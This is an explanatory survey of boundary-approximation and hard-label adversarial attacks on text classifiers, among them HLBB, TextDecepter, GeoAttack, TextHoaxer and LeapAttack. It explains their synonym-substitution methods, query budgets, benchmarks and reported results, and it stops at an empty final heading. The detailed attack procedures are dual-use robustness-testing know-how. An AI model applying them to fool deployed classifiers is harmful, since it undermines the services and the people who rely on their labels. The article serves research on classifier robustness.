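# Boundary-approximation attacks on text classifiers: GeoAttack, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and their successors

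## Text classifiers, decision boundaries and word vectors

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "sports" or "business" for a news story. Boundary-approximation attacks are methods for making a classifier mislabel a text by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. The attacker chooses the words using an estimate of where the classifier's label changes. Researchers use these attacks mainly to test how fragile a classifier is.

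One of the standard test sets contains the film review "It's weird, wonderful, and not necessarily for kids." *LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaced "wonderful" with "ravishing", which changed the predicted label from positive to negative. The new word is a little odd, but few readers would conclude that the reviewer now disliked the film. The classifier under attack is called the victim model and written f. An altered review x' is an adversarial example if f gives it a different label from the original review x, although its meaning should have stayed the same.

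A neural classifier turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers) before labeling it, so one can picture every text as a point in a space. The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted label changes, with the "wonderful" version on one side and the "ravishing" version on the other. No sentence exists halfway between the two, so an attacker can cross the boundary but will rarely land exactly on it.

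More than one change can usually move a text across the decision boundary. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, flipped the label of the same review by changing "necessarily" to "definitely". Their table lists the change as negative to positive, the reverse of the change in *LeapAttack*. Either their victim model misclassified the original or one of the two tables has the labels the wrong way round. Later papers call their attack HLBB.

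### What the attacker can see

How hard it is to find "ravishing" depends on what information the attacker can get from the victim model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in any number inside the model. The attacker could also compute the vector of the "wonderful" review and work out how far it lies from the boundary. In the soft-label setting, the attacker can only submit texts, but receives the probability of each label and could see if some other replacement made "positive" a little less likely. In the hard-label setting, the attacker receives only the label, "positive" or "negative".

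Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), who introduced GeoAttack in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, report the predicted label, the probability of the correct label and the distance to the decision boundary for a handful of texts. In a favourable review of a short film, they first replaced "great" with "smashing", which lowered the probability from 96.37% to 50.12% and the distance from 1.56 to 0.01. They then replaced "definitely" with "unquestionably", which lowered the probability to 15.88% and the distance to −0.79, where the minus sign means that the text had crossed the boundary. After the first replacement, a soft-label attacker would know that the text had almost crossed. A hard-label attacker would see only that the label was still "positive", and could not distinguish "smashing" from a replacement that had no effect.

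That missing signal rules out the most common way of attacking text. TextFooler, the soft-label attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, deletes each word in turn, ranks the words by how much the probability of the correct label changes, and starts replacing them from the top. With labels alone, nearly all of those deletions leave the label unchanged. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *TextHacker* that substitutions in an original text rarely change the label, but substitutions in a text that is already adversarial often change it back. Because labels carry more information on the adversarial side of the boundary, many hard-label attacks begin there. They use random initialisation (swapping in random synonyms until the label changes), then work back towards the original.

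Attacks that rely only on the predicted label are worth studying because a service can easily hide its confidence scores, as Saxena (2020) noted in *TextDecepter*, but can hardly hide the label, which its customers want. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses a more restrictive setting than this hard-label one: the attacker cannot observe even the predicted labels and gets one attempt with one altered text. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, are therefore not quite right to call the hard-label setting the most restrictive one.

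### Word vectors and synonym sets

An attacker needs to know roughly which words can replace which. Most of the attacks get this from word vectors, which represent each word in a vocabulary as a point in space. These vectors are usually learned from context, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. This includes many antonyms. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and those of "east" include "west". If an attacker used these words as synonyms, the text's meaning would reverse, and a change in the classifier's output would not show that it had made a mistake.

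Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, repaired this by adjusting finished vectors with the help of dictionaries. They measured the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos, where cos is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and minimised the sum of three costs:

- for every known pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two apart until their vectors stand at right angles;
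- for every known pair of synonyms, d itself, which pulls them together;
- for words that were neighbours to begin with, any increase in their distance, which keeps the rest of the map roughly in place.

Counter-fitting used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from two lexical databases, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The procedure moves vectors without adding dimensions, so the counter-fitted vectors keep their original 300.

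The attacker uses these vectors to compare words, but the victim represents words differently. Two of the three standard victims start from 200-dimensional GloVe vectors, and the third learns its own representation. A small change in the attacker's vectors may therefore be a large change in the victim's representation, or almost no change. GeoAttack is the exception, since it measures distances in the victim's own space and takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database.

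The attacker uses the map to build a synonym set for each word, which is a fixed list of permitted replacements that includes the word itself. Jin and colleagues took the 50 nearest words, dropped those with a cosine below 0.7, and kept only those with the same part of speech as the original. The part-of-speech filter excludes words like "afford", a verb that can't replace "expensive" in a sentence. Maheshwary and colleagues also took the top 50 with a part-of-speech filter, and 50 became the usual figure, though only by convention. Yu and colleagues allowed only the four nearest synonyms.

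With 50 options for each word, a 20-word sentence has 50^20 variants, or about 9.5 × 10^33. Trying them all at a billion texts a second would take about 3 × 10^17 years. Filtering the options down to four synonyms plus the original word still leaves 5^20 variants, about 95 trillion. Changing exactly one word of the sentence, with all 50 options available, gives 20 × 49 = 980 texts, which an attacker with 1,000 submissions could only just test. Changing exactly two gives 456,190.

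### The shared problem

Most of these attacks look for the same thing, the adversarial example closest in meaning to the original:

maximise Sim(x, x') subject to f(x') ≠ f(x),

where each word of x' comes from the synonym set of the word in the same position in x, and f labels x correctly to begin with. Sim is a score for closeness of meaning.

The attacker can compute Sim as often as needed without querying the victim, but checking whether f(x') ≠ f(x) requires submitting x' to it. In the hard-label setting, the result is a yes or no that changes only at the decision boundary, so the attacker has no slope to follow. However, restoring original words generally raises Sim, so the best x' will tend to lie just across the boundary, where restoring one more word would bring back the original label.

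Some attacks solve a variant of this problem. GeoAttack stops at the first text that changes the label, and TextHacker minimises the number of changed words instead of maximising Sim.

### How to score an attack

In the formula, Sim stands for semantic similarity. Nearly everyone computes it with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. The score is the cosine between the vectors of x and x', with a maximum of 1. It may not match human judgments of whether two texts have the same meaning.

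The perturbation rate is the share of words that the attacker changed, and lower is better. The "ravishing" review has one changed word out of eight, so its rate is 12.5%.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose label the attacker changed within the rules of the test. Those rules vary a great deal, and a success rate means very little without them. Ye and colleagues gave every method in the *LeapAttack* comparison the same random initialisation, so all of them succeeded on the same texts and differed only in similarity and perturbation rate. Each attack, including TextHoaxer, reduced one victim's accuracy on film reviews from 85.0% to 1.0%, a success rate of nearly 99%. Yu and colleagues tested TextHoaxer on the same dataset with the same type of victim and got 67.1%. They allowed four synonyms per word, counted an attack as a success only if it changed less than 25%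 of the words, and stopped at 2,000 queries.

A query is one text submitted to the victim, and the query budget is the number of queries allowed. In *TextHoaxer*, Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022) included the budget in the problem because real services limit how often a user can call them. They ran their main tests with 1,000 queries per text, and Liang and colleagues cut this to 100. The *LeapAttack* paper mentions that Microsoft's text analytics service allowed 5,000 free requests a month, enough to attack five texts with 1,000 queries each.

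### The usual datasets and victims

The same seven datasets recur in this literature, and most of the hard-label papers attack 1,000 texts from each. The average text lengths come from Maheshwary and colleagues.

- MR consists of single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, with an average of 20 words.
- AG News has news items of about 43 words under four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology.
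- Yahoo pairs questions from Yahoo Answers with their top answers, about 150 words in all, under ten topics.
- Yelp holds customer reviews of about 152 words, negative for one or two stars and positive for four or five.
- IMDB is film reviews again, but whole ones, at 215 words.
- SNLI is a test of inference: given a premise and a hypothesis, the classifier must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.
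- MNLI (also MultiNLI) sets the same task with sentences from many genres, among them fiction and government reports.

One changed word is 5% of an average MR sentence but less than half a percent of an average IMDB review, so perturbation rates on the two datasets are not comparable. The inference datasets are harder for the attacker in this respect because their texts are only eight to ten words long.

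Three victim models are standard. WordCNN is a convolutional network that scans the text through windows of three, four and five words. WordLSTM is a recurrent network with 150 hidden units that processes the words in order, in both directions. BERT base-uncased is a pre-trained transformer with 12 layers and 110 million parameters. All three are small and old by the standards of 2026, and researchers have only recently begun to add newer models. Liang and colleagues, for example, also attack Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3.

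### What "boundary approximation" means

The name "boundary-approximation" comes from Liang and colleagues, who divide hard-label attacks into evolutionary ones such as HLBB, which evolve a population of candidate texts, and boundary-approximation ones, which try to locate the decision boundary and move along it. They put GeoAttack, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack in the second group, but GeoAttack is not a hard-label attack. Meng and Wattenhofer describe it as a white-box attack, and it needs the victim model's parameters to run. Yu and colleagues list it under the correct setting.

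The three attacks also approximate different things. GeoAttack estimates the point on the boundary nearest to the current text, in the victim's own vector space. LeapAttack estimates a direction in the attacker's word-vector space. It moves a text close to the boundary, tries some synonyms, and infers from the labels which direction leads further into the wrong class. TextHoaxer uses a perturbation matrix P, which contains, for each position in the text, the vector of the replacement word minus that of the original. It estimates how Sim changes when P changes slightly, and uses the boundary only to check that the text is still adversarial, so "boundary approximation" describes it only loosely.

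## Finding a boundary from labels: image attacks and an early genetic text attack

TextHoaxer and LeapAttack improve an adversarial example by estimating a direction from random trials, an idea taken from attacks on image classifiers. Their method for first getting a text across the boundary comes from HLBB, an earlier genetic text attack.

### Following a boundary through pixels

An image is a list of numbers, so an attacker can shift it by any small amount in any direction and submit the result. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, used this freedom in Boundary Attack, which they present as the first effective hard-label attack on large image classifiers. It starts from an image of random pixels that the victim already puts in a wrong class, then moves towards the original in small steps. Each step makes a random move that keeps the distance to the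 original constant, then a move towards the original. The attack keeps the new image if the label is still wrong and otherwise returns to the previous one.

The attack also uses the labels to set the length of its steps. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. When far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local curve of the boundary, and the attack shortens them.

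Boundary Attack's final images differed from the originals about as little as those from attacks with full access to gradients. But it needed far more queries, an average of 1.2 million per image against ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. Much of Boundary Attack's inefficiency comes from rejected steps, each of which uses a query but leaves the search where it was.

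Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, stopped searching for an image and searched for a direction instead. For any direction θ away from the original image x, they defined

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(x),

which is the distance to the decision boundary in that direction. The label jumps from one value to another, but g usually changes gradually as θ turns, so the attacker has a slope to follow after all. To measure g, the attacker submits points further and further out until the label changes, then halves the last interval again and again. To estimate the slope, the attacker turns the direction slightly, by adding βu, where u is a random vector and β is 0.005, and measures again:

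ĝ = (g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u.

The attacker moves θ towards u if the boundary is nearer in the turned direction, and away from u if it is further. Cheng and colleagues averaged 20 of these estimates for each move. With roughly 125,000 queries per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their attack's average distance was 4.71, compared with 5.98 for Boundary Attack. They also used the method on a classifier made of decision trees, which has no gradients.

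However, each value of g requires a separate search. *Sign-OPT* (2019) reduced this to one query by checking only whether the boundary is nearer or further in the new direction. The attacker submits the point at the old distance in that direction, and a wrong label means the boundary is nearer.

### A direction from plus and minus signs

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used single labels too, but collected them around a point on the boundary. Write φ(z) = +1 if the victim gives the image z a wrong label, and −1 if it gives z the original label. The attack starts from an image with a wrong label and then repeats four steps:

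1. Binary search. The attacker submits the midpoint between the current image and the original, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and continues until the interval is tiny. The result, x_t, lies just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Random probes. The attacker submits B images, each at a small distance δ from x_t in a random direction u_b. The first round uses 100 probes, and later rounds use more.
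3. A direction. The attacker adds up the probe directions, with a plus sign for each probe that had a wrong label and a minus sign for each that had the original one.
4. A step. The attacker moves from x_t in the estimated direction, by the distance between x_t and the original divided by √t, where t is the number of the round. If the new image has the original label, the attacker halves the step until the label is wrong.

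The estimator in the third step is

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) u_b,

and it approximates the direction that leads most quickly into the wrong class. It may seem odd to move away from the boundary when the aim is to get closer to the original. The gain comes from the next binary search, which goes back towards the original along a different line and meets the boundary at a nearer point.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels. Let a and b be the changes to them, so that the original image is at (0, 0), and let the label be wrong wherever 3a + 4b > 12. The attacker doesn't know this rule. The nearest point on the boundary is 2.4 from the original image, in the direction (0.6, 0.8).

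The attacker starts at (6, 0), where the label is wrong. The binary search tries (3, 0), which has the original label, then (4.5, 0), which has a wrong one. It next tries (3.75, 0), which has the original label, then (4.125, 0), which has a wrong one, and stops there, at a distance of 4.125 from the original input.

Now the attacker sends four probes with δ = 1, which happen to point right, up, left and down. The first two have wrong labels and the last two have the original label, so

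v = ¼ [(1, 0) + (0, 1) − (−1, 0) − (0, −1)] = (0.5, 0.5).

The estimated direction is at 45 degrees, and the true one is at about 53. A step of length 4.125 leads to (7.04, 2.92), where the label is still wrong, and the binary search from there ends about 2.79 from the original. This one round removed more than three-quarters of the avoidable distance, using four bits to estimate the direction. Even if the attacker got the same crude estimate in every round, the distance would settle near 2.42.

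Random probes give a much noisier estimate for real images, which have thousands of dimensions. One source of noise is a binary search that stops a little too far inside the wrong class, so that nearly all probes get wrong labels. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average answer from each answer, and divide by B − 1 instead of B. With 90 answers of +1 and 10 of −1, the average is 0.8 and the weights become 0.2 and −1.8, so each −1 counts nine times as much as each +1. LeapAttack uses the same weighting.

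With 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Chen and colleagues' attack reached a median distance of 0.56 against one ResNet classifier, compared with 2.07 for Cheng and colleagues' attack and 2.78 for Boundary Attack. The ranking of the two older attacks is less settled. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues found that Cheng and colleagues' attack reached a smaller distance than Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries (13.91 against 31.95) but a larger one at 20,000 (5.26 against 2.71). Cheng and colleagues found their attack ahead at over 100,000 queries, but they reported averages rather than medians, so neither result disproves the other.

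Researchers are still refining image attacks of this kind in 2026. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search over directions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) starts at a boundary point and improves the direction from there. *GuidedRay* (2026) looks for directions that lead to one chosen wrong class.

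### Three obstacles in text

Pixels are discrete too, with 256 levels for each colour, but the gaps between levels are small enough for an attacker to ignore, unlike the gaps between words.

Suppose the plane in the example is now a map of words, and the attacker wants to replace one word of a text. The original word is at (0, 0), and its synonym set contains three other words, at (6, 0), (3, 3) and (2, 1). If the boundary stays where it was, substituting the word at (6, 0) or (3, 3) changes the label, but substituting the word at (2, 1) does not. The attacker starts from (6, 0), as before.

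The binary search fails first, because it needs the victim's label at (3, 0) and no word lies there. LeapAttack instead restores original words, which moves a text closer to the boundary in whole-word jumps.

Text also limits the attacker's probes. From (6, 0), the attacker can test only three moves, one to each of the other words. All three are long, and none goes right or down. Chen and colleagues proved that, for a smooth boundary, their estimate points in the right direction on average as δ shrinks to zero. An attacker cannot shrink the difference between two words, so this guarantee does not carry over, and a text version of the estimator can be biased. TextHoaxer draws random directions anyway and then moves to nearby synonyms. In the *LeapAttack* paper, Ye and colleagues object that such directions may reach only some of the available synonyms.

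The third obstacle would remain even if the attacker knew the true direction, (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 6 from (6, 0) leads to (9.6, 4.8), where there is no word. The nearest permitted word is at (6, 0), so rounding returns the attacker to the start. The word at (3, 3) would be a better choice because it also changes the label and is closer to the original. In a real text, the attacker must round at every changed position, and the rounded words together may restore the original label even when the unrounded step would not.

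### HLBB, a search through real texts only

HLBB avoids these obstacles by searching only among texts that an attacker can submit, without using directions or gradients. Maheshwary and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of candidate solutions by mixing and altering them, because it works directly on discrete choices.

The attack begins with random initialisation. It picks 30% of the positions in the text at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms one by one, checking the label after each replacement and stopping as soon as it changes. If the label is still correct after the last replacement, the later stages have no misclassified text to start from.

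The starting text usually has far more replaced words than necessary, so the second stage, which Maheshwary and colleagues call search-space reduction, restores some of them. HLBB first puts each original word back on its own and checks whether the text is still adversarial. It ranks the words that pass by how similar the resulting text is to the original, then restores them cumulatively in that order until one more would bring back the correct label.

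The second pass is necessary because the effect of restoring one word depends on which others are still replaced. Suppose initialisation replaced three words, and the label stays wrong if only the first or only the second is restored, but becomes correct if only the third is. HLBB restores whichever of the first two gives the higher similarity, then tries to restore the other. If that brings back the correct label, HLBB undoes the second restoration and continues with two replaced words. For an average IMDB review, initialisation replaces at most about 64 words, and the two early stages together use fewer than 200 queries.

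The genetic stage then looks for better synonyms at the positions that are still changed, using three operations.

- **Mutation** takes one replaced position and tries the original word there. If the text is no longer adversarial, it tries every synonym in the set, discards those that restore the correct label, and keeps the one with the highest similarity to the original text. One mutation for each replaced position gives the first group of candidates.
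- **Selection** draws two parents from the group. The chance of drawing a candidate with similarity z is proportional to e^z, which is a mild preference: a candidate with a similarity of 0.9 is only about 1.35 times as likely as one with 0.6.
- **Crossover** builds a new text by taking the word at each position from one parent or the other at random. HLBB does this 29 times, filters out unsuitable results, and mutates the remaining texts at one random position each.

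The best text so far always stays in the group. HLBB repeats the cycle up to 100 times, with at most 25 mutations for any one position.

### What HLBB achieved, and at what cost

Against BERT, HLBB lowered accuracy on IMDB from 90.0% to 1.1% by changing 3.1% of the words, and on MR from 86.0% to 7.4% by changing 10.7%. TextFooler left accuracy at 13.6% on IMDB and 11.5% on MR, and changed 6.1% and 16.7% of the words, even though it could use the classifier's probabilities. Maheshwary and colleagues wrote that HLBB lowered both figures by about a third or more on every dataset and victim. Their table contradicts this. On SNLI with BERT, for example, accuracy was 4.0% after TextFooler and 5.2% after HLBB.

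Still, it is surprising that HLBB usually did better despite having less information. This is probably because it searches for longer. TextFooler replaces words until the label changes and then stops, whereas HLBB starts its main search at that point. Maheshwary and colleagues gave no query counts, so their comparison doesn't show whether HLBB's method is better or whether it did better because it searched for longer.

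One mutation can take about 50 queries, most of them for synonyms. With 25 mutations per position, a text with three replaced words could therefore use roughly 3,750 queries on mutation alone. The part-of-speech filter reduces this, since many words have fewer than 50 permitted synonyms, but the total can easily pass the 1,000 queries that TextHoaxer's main tests allowed. In *TextHoaxer*, Ye and colleagues attribute the high query use to the genetic algorithm, which must create many candidates before it can search well. Their method keeps a single candidate instead.

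Maheshwary and colleagues also ran tests on BERT with stages of the attack removed, which show how much each stage contributes. Each cell gives the perturbation rate and the semantic similarity.

| Stages after initialisation | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1%, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.57 | 34.6%, 0.22 |
| Restoring words only | 6.0%, 0.80 | 9.7%, 0.74 | 21.0%, 0.26 |
| Genetic stage only | 4.2%, 0.81 | 7.2%, 0.74 | 18.0%, 0.37 |
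| Both | 3.1%, 0.89 | 6.7%, 0.80 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

Restoring words, the less demanding stage, accounts for between three-quarters and five-sixths of the total fall in the perturbation rate. On IMDB it accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in similarity. On SNLI, whose texts are very short, it contributes 0.04 of the 0.23 gain in similarity, and the rest comes from finding better synonyms. Restoring words also helps the genetic stage, which ran at least five times slower without it. Later attacks that dropped the genetic algorithm therefore had good reason to keep restoring words.

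The starting point also matters. When Maheshwary and colleagues let initialisation use any word in the vocabulary instead of a synonym, the later stages did not fully correct for the worse start, and the final perturbation rate on MR rose from 10.7% to 18.0% while similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.53.

An adversarial text close to one victim model's boundary may be well inside the correct region of another's. The IMDB reviews that HLBB altered to fool BERT reduced WordCNN's accuracy only from 89.2% to 85.0%. Altered texts transferred much better on SNLI, where those made for BERT reduced ESIM's accuracy from 86.0% to 53.0%. This may be because a single word makes up a much larger part of an SNLI text than of an IMDB review.

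### An earlier claim to be first

Saxena released *TextDecepter* in August 2020 and claimed to be the first to explore hard-label attacks on text. Maheshwary and colleagues released HLBB four months later, also believing that they were the first, and later papers commonly call HLBB the first such attack. Both claims are questionable, because Maheshwary and colleagues themselves list a 2017 attack by Zhao, Dua and Singh that uses only the victim's decisions, although it also needs training data for a generative network.

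TextDecepter starts on the correct side of the boundary and uses the victim's labels for fragments of the text. Suppose a positive review has four sentences, and the victim labels two of them positive and two negative when given each alone. The attacker joins the two negative sentences with one of the positive ones. If the victim labels this fragment positive, the fragment is probably closer to the boundary than the whole review. A synonym that turns the fragment negative is then likely to move the whole review toward negative, even if the review's label has not changed yet. The method assumes that the sentiments of separate sentences add up, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

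The fragments seem to provide a useful signal. TextDecepter reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 88.3% to 30.9% with them, but only to 63.2% without them. Once the label of the whole text changes, the attack restores the original words wherever the replacements aren't needed to keep the new label, much as HLBB does.

TextDecepter succeeded less often than HLBB, which reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.1% on the same dataset. Saxena did count queries, however, and attacking BERT took about 190 per text on MR and 1,720 on IMDB. Saxena also attacked Google's commercial language service, whose accuracy on MR fell from 76.4% to 16.6% after about 127 queries per review.

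### The ceiling set by random initialisation

TextDecepter has its own way of reaching the boundary, so it has its own success rate. For an attack that begins with random initialisation, the success rate is the share of texts on which initialisation succeeds. The attack fails if initialisation finds no text with a wrong label. Otherwise it succeeds, because every later stage keeps only adversarial texts and can always return the one it started from. Two attacks with the same initialisation therefore have the same success rate.

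This is why *TextHoaxer* reports a single accuracy for all six methods in each test. On AG News, every method left BERT with 2.8% accuracy, WordCNN with 1.4% and WordLSTM with 5.7%. The methods differed in other measures. Against BERT, similarity ranged from 57.6% for TextFooler to 63.2% for TextHoaxer, and the perturbation rate from 19.0% down to 15.8%. TextFooler and the other soft-label methods had to work with labels instead of probabilities, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well they do in the setting they were designed for.

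Ye and colleagues describe the result of random initialisation as the upper bound on the success rate. This is true for attacks that begin with random initialisation, but other attacks might fool the victim more often, because random initialisation tries only a tiny share of the possible texts and may miss an adversarial one.

The highest success rate an attack can reach also depends on how many words it is allowed to change. HLBB left BERT with 7.4% accuracy on MR in its own paper and 1.0% in *TextHoaxer*. In the HLBB paper, Maheshwary and colleagues stopped initialisation after replacing 30% of the words and filtered out results with more than 25% changed. In *LeapAttack*, Ye and colleagues describe an initialisation that continues until the label changes. If they used the same procedure in *TextHoaxer*, it would explain much of the difference.

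Methods that share a starting point can also differ in success rate when a test limits how many words may be changed, as the *TextHacker* tests do, because an attack that restores more of the original words will stay within the limit more often.

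## GeoAttack: projecting synonyms towards the boundary with full model access

GeoAttack starts from the original text, so it needs no random initialisation, and moves the text towards the boundary by replacing one word at a time. It uses the victim model's parameters to choose each replacement, so it is a white-box attack, although Liang and colleagues list it as hard-label. An attacker who saw only labels could not complete a single round, because each round needs the model's probabilities to rank the words, its gradients to find the boundary, and its internal vector for each text to compare the synonyms.

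### A space of whole texts

Meng and Wattenhofer divide the victim classifier into an encoder, which turns a text of any length into a vector v of fixed size, and a final part, which turns v into a probability for each label. They attacked a convolutional network and a recurrent one, both with 100-dimensional GloVe vectors as input and hidden layers of 128 dimensions.

GeoAttack does all its geometry in the space of v, where each point represents a whole text. Replacing one word can move v a long way or hardly at all, depending on the rest of the text. TextHoaxer works in a space of word vectors instead.

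This choice of space avoids the rounding problem. GeoAttack calculates a point on the boundary and uses it only as a target. It encodes a number of real texts and checks which of them makes the most progress towards that point, so it doesn't need to find a text with exactly that vector, which almost certainly doesn't exist.

### One round of the attack

Each round replaces at most one word:

1. **Rank the words.** For each word that the attack has not yet tried, GeoAttack calculates the saliency S = P(y | x) − P(y | x₀). Here y is the correct label and x₀ is the text with that word blanked out, which means swapping in an unknown word whose vector is all zeros. The word with the highest saliency is next in line for replacement. Punctuation and words outside the victim's vocabulary don't take part.
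2. **Find the boundary.** The attack encodes the current text as v and uses DeepFool, described below, to find the nearest boundary point b. The direction from v to b, scaled to length 1, is u = (b − v) / ‖b − v‖.
3. **Test the synonyms.** For each WordNet synonym of the chosen word, the attack encodes the text with that synonym in place. If the new vector is v′, the displacement is d = v′ − v, and its projection d · u is the progress made towards b.
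4. **Keep the best.** The synonym with the largest projection goes into the text. If even the largest projection is negative, the original word stays.

The attack stops as soon as the label changes. Otherwise it removes the word from its list and starts a new round with a new ranking and boundary point. It makes at most 50 replacements on IMDB and 25 on AG News, where 25 words are more than half of an average text. It never restores original words, so unnecessary replacements remain.

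The IMDB reviews in these tests averaged 258 words, so eight rounds of ranking could take about 2,000 runs of the model before the attack tested any synonyms. No query budget applies, however, because the attacker makes these runs on a private copy of the victim model.

### DeepFool and the distance to a plane

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set out to find the smallest change that makes an image classifier change its label. Their method builds on the formula for the distance from a point to a plane. Suppose a classifier has two labels and chooses between them by the sign of a score h(v) = w · v + c, where w is a vector of weights and c is a constant. The boundary is the plane where h is zero. Its distance from v is |h(v)| / ‖w‖, and its nearest point is

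b = v − h(v) w / ‖w‖².

The two-pixel image example from the previous section had a boundary of this kind, with w = (3, 4) and c = −12. At the point (0, 0), the score is −12 and the length of w is 5, so the distance to the boundary is 2.4 and the nearest boundary point is (1.44, 1.92). A white-box attacker can calculate the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the weights, whereas the hard-label attacker in that example had to estimate it from random probes.

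Most neural networks have curved boundaries, so DeepFool uses the gradient to replace the score with its best linear approximation at the current point, jumps to where that approximation is zero, and repeats. For example, suppose the score is a² − 9 for a single number a, with the boundary at a = 3. Starting from a = 5, the first jump lands at 3.4 and the next at about 3.02. Such jumps can approach a boundary without ever crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total move by 2%. Here that gives 2.98, just across the boundary.

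With more than two labels, DeepFool calculates the distance to the boundary with each wrong label and moves the input towards the nearest one. It isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible change, but on one large image network its average change was about 25 times smaller than that of an earlier single-step gradient method.

GeoAttack needs only the direction. Suppose the current text is at (0, 0) and u is (0.6, 0.8). One synonym would move the text by (2, 1) and another by (3, −1). The projections are

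- (2, 1) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0
- (3, −1) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0

GeoAttack picks the synonym with the displacement (2, 1), which leaves the text 0.4 from the boundary. The displacement (3, −1) is longer (3.16 against 2.24), but most of it runs parallel to the boundary. The projection measures progress exactly if the boundary is flat, but if it curves, a sideways move may also change the text's distance from it, which the projection doesn't measure.

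### Three replacements in a film review

One published example is a negative review of *Planet of the Dinosaurs*, whose writer complains that there are not enough dinosaurs "to save us from our boredom". GeoAttack needed three word replacements to change the classifier's label to positive.

| Replacement | Distance to the boundary | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 84.19% |
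| boredom → ennui | 0.56 | 76.55% |
| save → preserve | 0.25 | 62.62% |
| unfortunately → regrettably | −0.14 | 42.93% |

The three steps get longer (0.24, 0.31 and 0.39), even though GeoAttack replaces the most salient word first. Blanking out a word measures how much the victim relies on it, not how far its synonyms can move the text. "Boredom" may have been the word the victim relied on most and still had no synonym that moved the text far.

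The table also suggests that the geometry does less work than it seems to. Only one layer separates v from the probabilities in these victims, which should make the boundary between two labels flat. In that case the distance fixes the probability p of the correct label:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ‖w‖ × distance.

For the unaltered dinosaur review, the left side is 1.67, and dividing it by 0.80 gives about 2.1. Meng and Wattenhofer list nine distances for three film reviews, and seven of them give a ratio between 2.0 and 2.1. One of the other two distances is 0.01, which is too small for its ratio to mean much. The other is −1.89, for a review in which "tedious" became "wordy" and the probability was 40.21%. The formula gives −0.19 for that probability, so −1.89 is probably a misprint.

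If the boundary is flat and there are only two labels, the synonym with the largest projection is the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most. A soft-label attacker could find the same synonym from the probabilities, without knowing v, b or any gradient. With more labels, the two rules can select different synonyms, because a synonym can lower the correct label's probability by raising that of several wrong labels, while GeoAttack measures only the movement towards the nearest boundary.

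### Results against PWWS

Meng and Wattenhofer compared GeoAttack with Probability Weighted Word Saliency (PWWS), a 2019 attack by Ren and colleagues. PWWS is also greedy and uses word saliency and the probability of the correct label. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average share of words replaced.

| Dataset and victim | GeoAttack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 96.12%, 3.19% | 88.95%, 3.59% |
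| IMDB, recurrent | 99.09%, 2.97% | 84.09%, 3.79% |
| AG News, convolutional | 86.49%, 16.33% | 85.95%, 10.01% |
| AG News, recurrent | 87.08%, 14.91% | 79.90%, 15.33% |

GeoAttack has the higher success rate in every row, but PWWS did better overall against the convolutional network on AG News. The success rates there are almost equal, and GeoAttack replaced 16.33% of the words while PWWS replaced 10.01%, which is about seven words instead of four in a 43-word news item.

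The samples also differed in size. GeoAttack ran on every correctly classified text in the test sets, which hold 25,000 reviews and 7,600 news items, while PWWS ran on 1,000 random texts from each. An earlier version of the paper explains that the original PWWS code was too slow for the full sets, a remark Meng and Wattenhofer dropped from the final version. With 1,000 texts, a success rate of about 86% is uncertain by roughly two points either way. The half-point gap on AG News could therefore be sampling noise, but the gaps of 7 to 15 points in the other rows are too large for that.

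The cause of those gaps is less clear. GeoAttack's lead is largest on IMDB, but IMDB has only two labels, so the projection rule should pick the same synonyms there as a rule based on probability. The new ranking after each replacement may have helped, or some other difference between the two programs may be responsible. On AG News, the geometry could make a difference because there are four labels, but the results are mixed.

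Meng and Wattenhofer suggest that AG News was harder to attack than IMDB because it has more labels and shorter texts. The attack replaced about eight words in a 258-word IMDB review (about 3%) and six or seven in a 43-word AG News item (15% or 16%), so the difference in replacement rates is mostly due to text length.

### What human readers noticed

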